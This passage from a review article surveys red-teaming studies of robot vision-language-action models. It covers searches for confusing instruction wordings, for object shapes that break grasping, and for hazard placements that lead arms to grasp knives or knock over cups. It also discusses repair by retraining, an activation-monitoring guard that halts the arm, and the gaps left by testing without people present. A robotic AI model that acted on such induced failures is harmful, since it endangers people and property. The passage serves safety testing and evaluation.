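Srikanth and colleagues attached the new wordings to existing demonstrations and retrained three models. Training on Q-DIG's wordings raised OpenVLA-OFT's success on unseen Q-DIG wordings from 63.9% to 88.9%, but on ERT's wordings only from 66.2% to 66.9%. This is the same pattern as with π₀.₅ and the CMA-ES failures. Training on ERT's wordings carried over better, raising success on the Q-DIG set to 76.4%.

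The other models gave different results. π₀.₅ gained 5 to 6 points on average, whether the wordings came from plain rephrasing or a search. GR00T N1.6 gained about 20 points on all three kinds of unseen wording after training with Q-DIG, but its success on the original instructions fell from 77.0% to 64.8%. For OpenVLA-OFT, plain rephrasing was the worst of the three methods on one benchmark, where it cut success on the original instructions from 97.4% to 62.2%, but it had the best average on another. Because the results vary this much, a developer would have to test each combination of model and training set.

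On a real robot arm, retraining raised success with one wording from 0 out of 10 to 7 out of 10, which is very unlikely to be chance. Success with another wording rose from 8 to 9, which could easily be chance. Both wordings came from Q-DIG, though neither was in the training data. The 40 participants had also written two instructions for each of five tasks, one natural and one meant to confuse the robot. Those 400 instructions would make a better test because no search produced them.

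### Changing the objects

In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for object shapes that make a robot fail. Their program moves selected points on a 3D model of an object, smooths the surface between them and simulates the robot with the new shape. Across 22 household objects, the worst shapes lowered grasping success by an average of 76% relative to the originals. Moving the same points at random, without learning from earlier results, lowered it by 65%. With a tight limit on how far the points could move, the search still lowered success by 58%.

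One study tested repair by retraining a policy that inserts a USB plug. Separate copies of the policy each trained on the normal plug and one difficult plug. Success rose from 25.0% to 87.8% on one difficult plug and from 45.0% to 93.8% on another. The researchers then 3D-printed both difficult plugs and ran 40 trials with each on a real arm, where success rose from 22.5% to 90% with one and from 55% to 82.5% with the other.

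The policies transferred impressively to the real arm, but Goel and colleagues report testing each one only on the normal plug and the bad shape it had trained on. Testing each policy on the other bad shape would have been a simple way to check whether the training helped with bad shapes it hadn't included. On the normal plug, one policy maintained its performance, but the other's success rate fell from 96% to 87.5% in simulation, so it failed about three times as often. The paper nevertheless describes performance on the normal plug as preserved.

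### Stopping the robot instead of retraining it

A retrained robot can complete its task and still do something dangerous on the way. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for such cases. It records the gripper's path in an ordinary run, puts an object such as a knife or a cup where the gripper will pass or close, and moves the object closer, over at most ten rounds, until the robot grasps it or knocks it over. Across six models, the robot behaved unsafely in 64.9% to 95.5% of runs. More capable models tended to be less safe. OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 76.5% for the older OpenVLA, but it also had more unsafe runs (90.5% against 64.9%). In three tasks on a real arm, with a knife on the target object or cups in the way, the unsafe rate was over 80%.

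Zhang and colleagues trained a separate guard instead of retraining the robot. The guard monitors the activations of one model, π₀, and halts the arm when it predicts danger. It lowered the unsafe rate from 90.9% to 31.4% on familiar tasks, and from 98.3% to 46.7% on two tasks left out of its training. In harmless scenes, it also lowered the success rate by 4 and 10 percentage points, respectively.

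A guard leaves the robot's skills unchanged when it doesn't intervene, so it avoids the forgetting that retraining causes. But nearly half of the runs on unfamiliar tasks were still unsafe with the guard. Halting isn't always safe either, because an arm that stops at full stretch while holding a pot of boiling water still overloads its shoulder joint.

### What these tests say about interaction

None of these four studies includes a simulated person. Q-DIG comes closest, because its instructions represent what a user might say. But the robot receives each instruction only once, and nobody reacts when it reaches for the wrong can. A real user might rephrase the request, grab the arm or move the can. RedVLA's hazard categories cover damage to objects, the robot and the surroundings, plus the misuse of dangerous items, but its simulations contain no people who could be hurt.

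Developers can still use the studies to check whether a robot copes with the variety that people bring into its surroundings, such as oddly placed bowls, dim lamps, unusual plugs and long-winded requests. But the studies can't show whether a fix still works once a person adapts to it. If retraining makes a robot move sooner, the person may start to hesitate or reach in earlier, leading to situations that no training run contained.

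Learning from successes could also reinforce mistakes in shared tasks. If the robot heads for the wrong bottle and a joystick user steers the gripper to the right one, the run counts as a success. A method like Q-DEG would then train the robot to repeat everything it did, including the approach to the wrong bottle. Developers would need to check whether the robot or the person was responsible for the success, or score how much the person had to correct.

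The evidence with simulated people is more limited, and consists mainly of the edited cost function and the robot retrained on RIGID's failures. He and colleagues searched for failures again after retraining, which gives the RIGID experiment one advantage over the four newer studies. Zhao, Srikanth, Goel and their colleagues tested the retrained robots on failures of the old ones. Such a test can show that old weaknesses are gone, but a retrained network may have new ones where the old network was sound, and checking for those requires another search. For Q-DEG, that would take another 3,200 rollouts per model.

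Failures from real use would be an even more independent test. In F4R, a vision-language model identifies failed runs in videos of deployed robots and infers their causes. The system then rebuilds the objects and their layout in a simulator, retrains the robot there and sends it back to work. Each training scene therefore starts from a real failure, but people are exposed to that failure before the robot is retrained, so the method suits harmless failures, such as a misplaced cup, better than dangerous ones involving boiling water. A developer could also keep some of the rebuilt scenes out of training and use them to test a robot trained only on failures from a search. If that robot did no better on them than before its training, the search had led the developer to fix the wrong failures.
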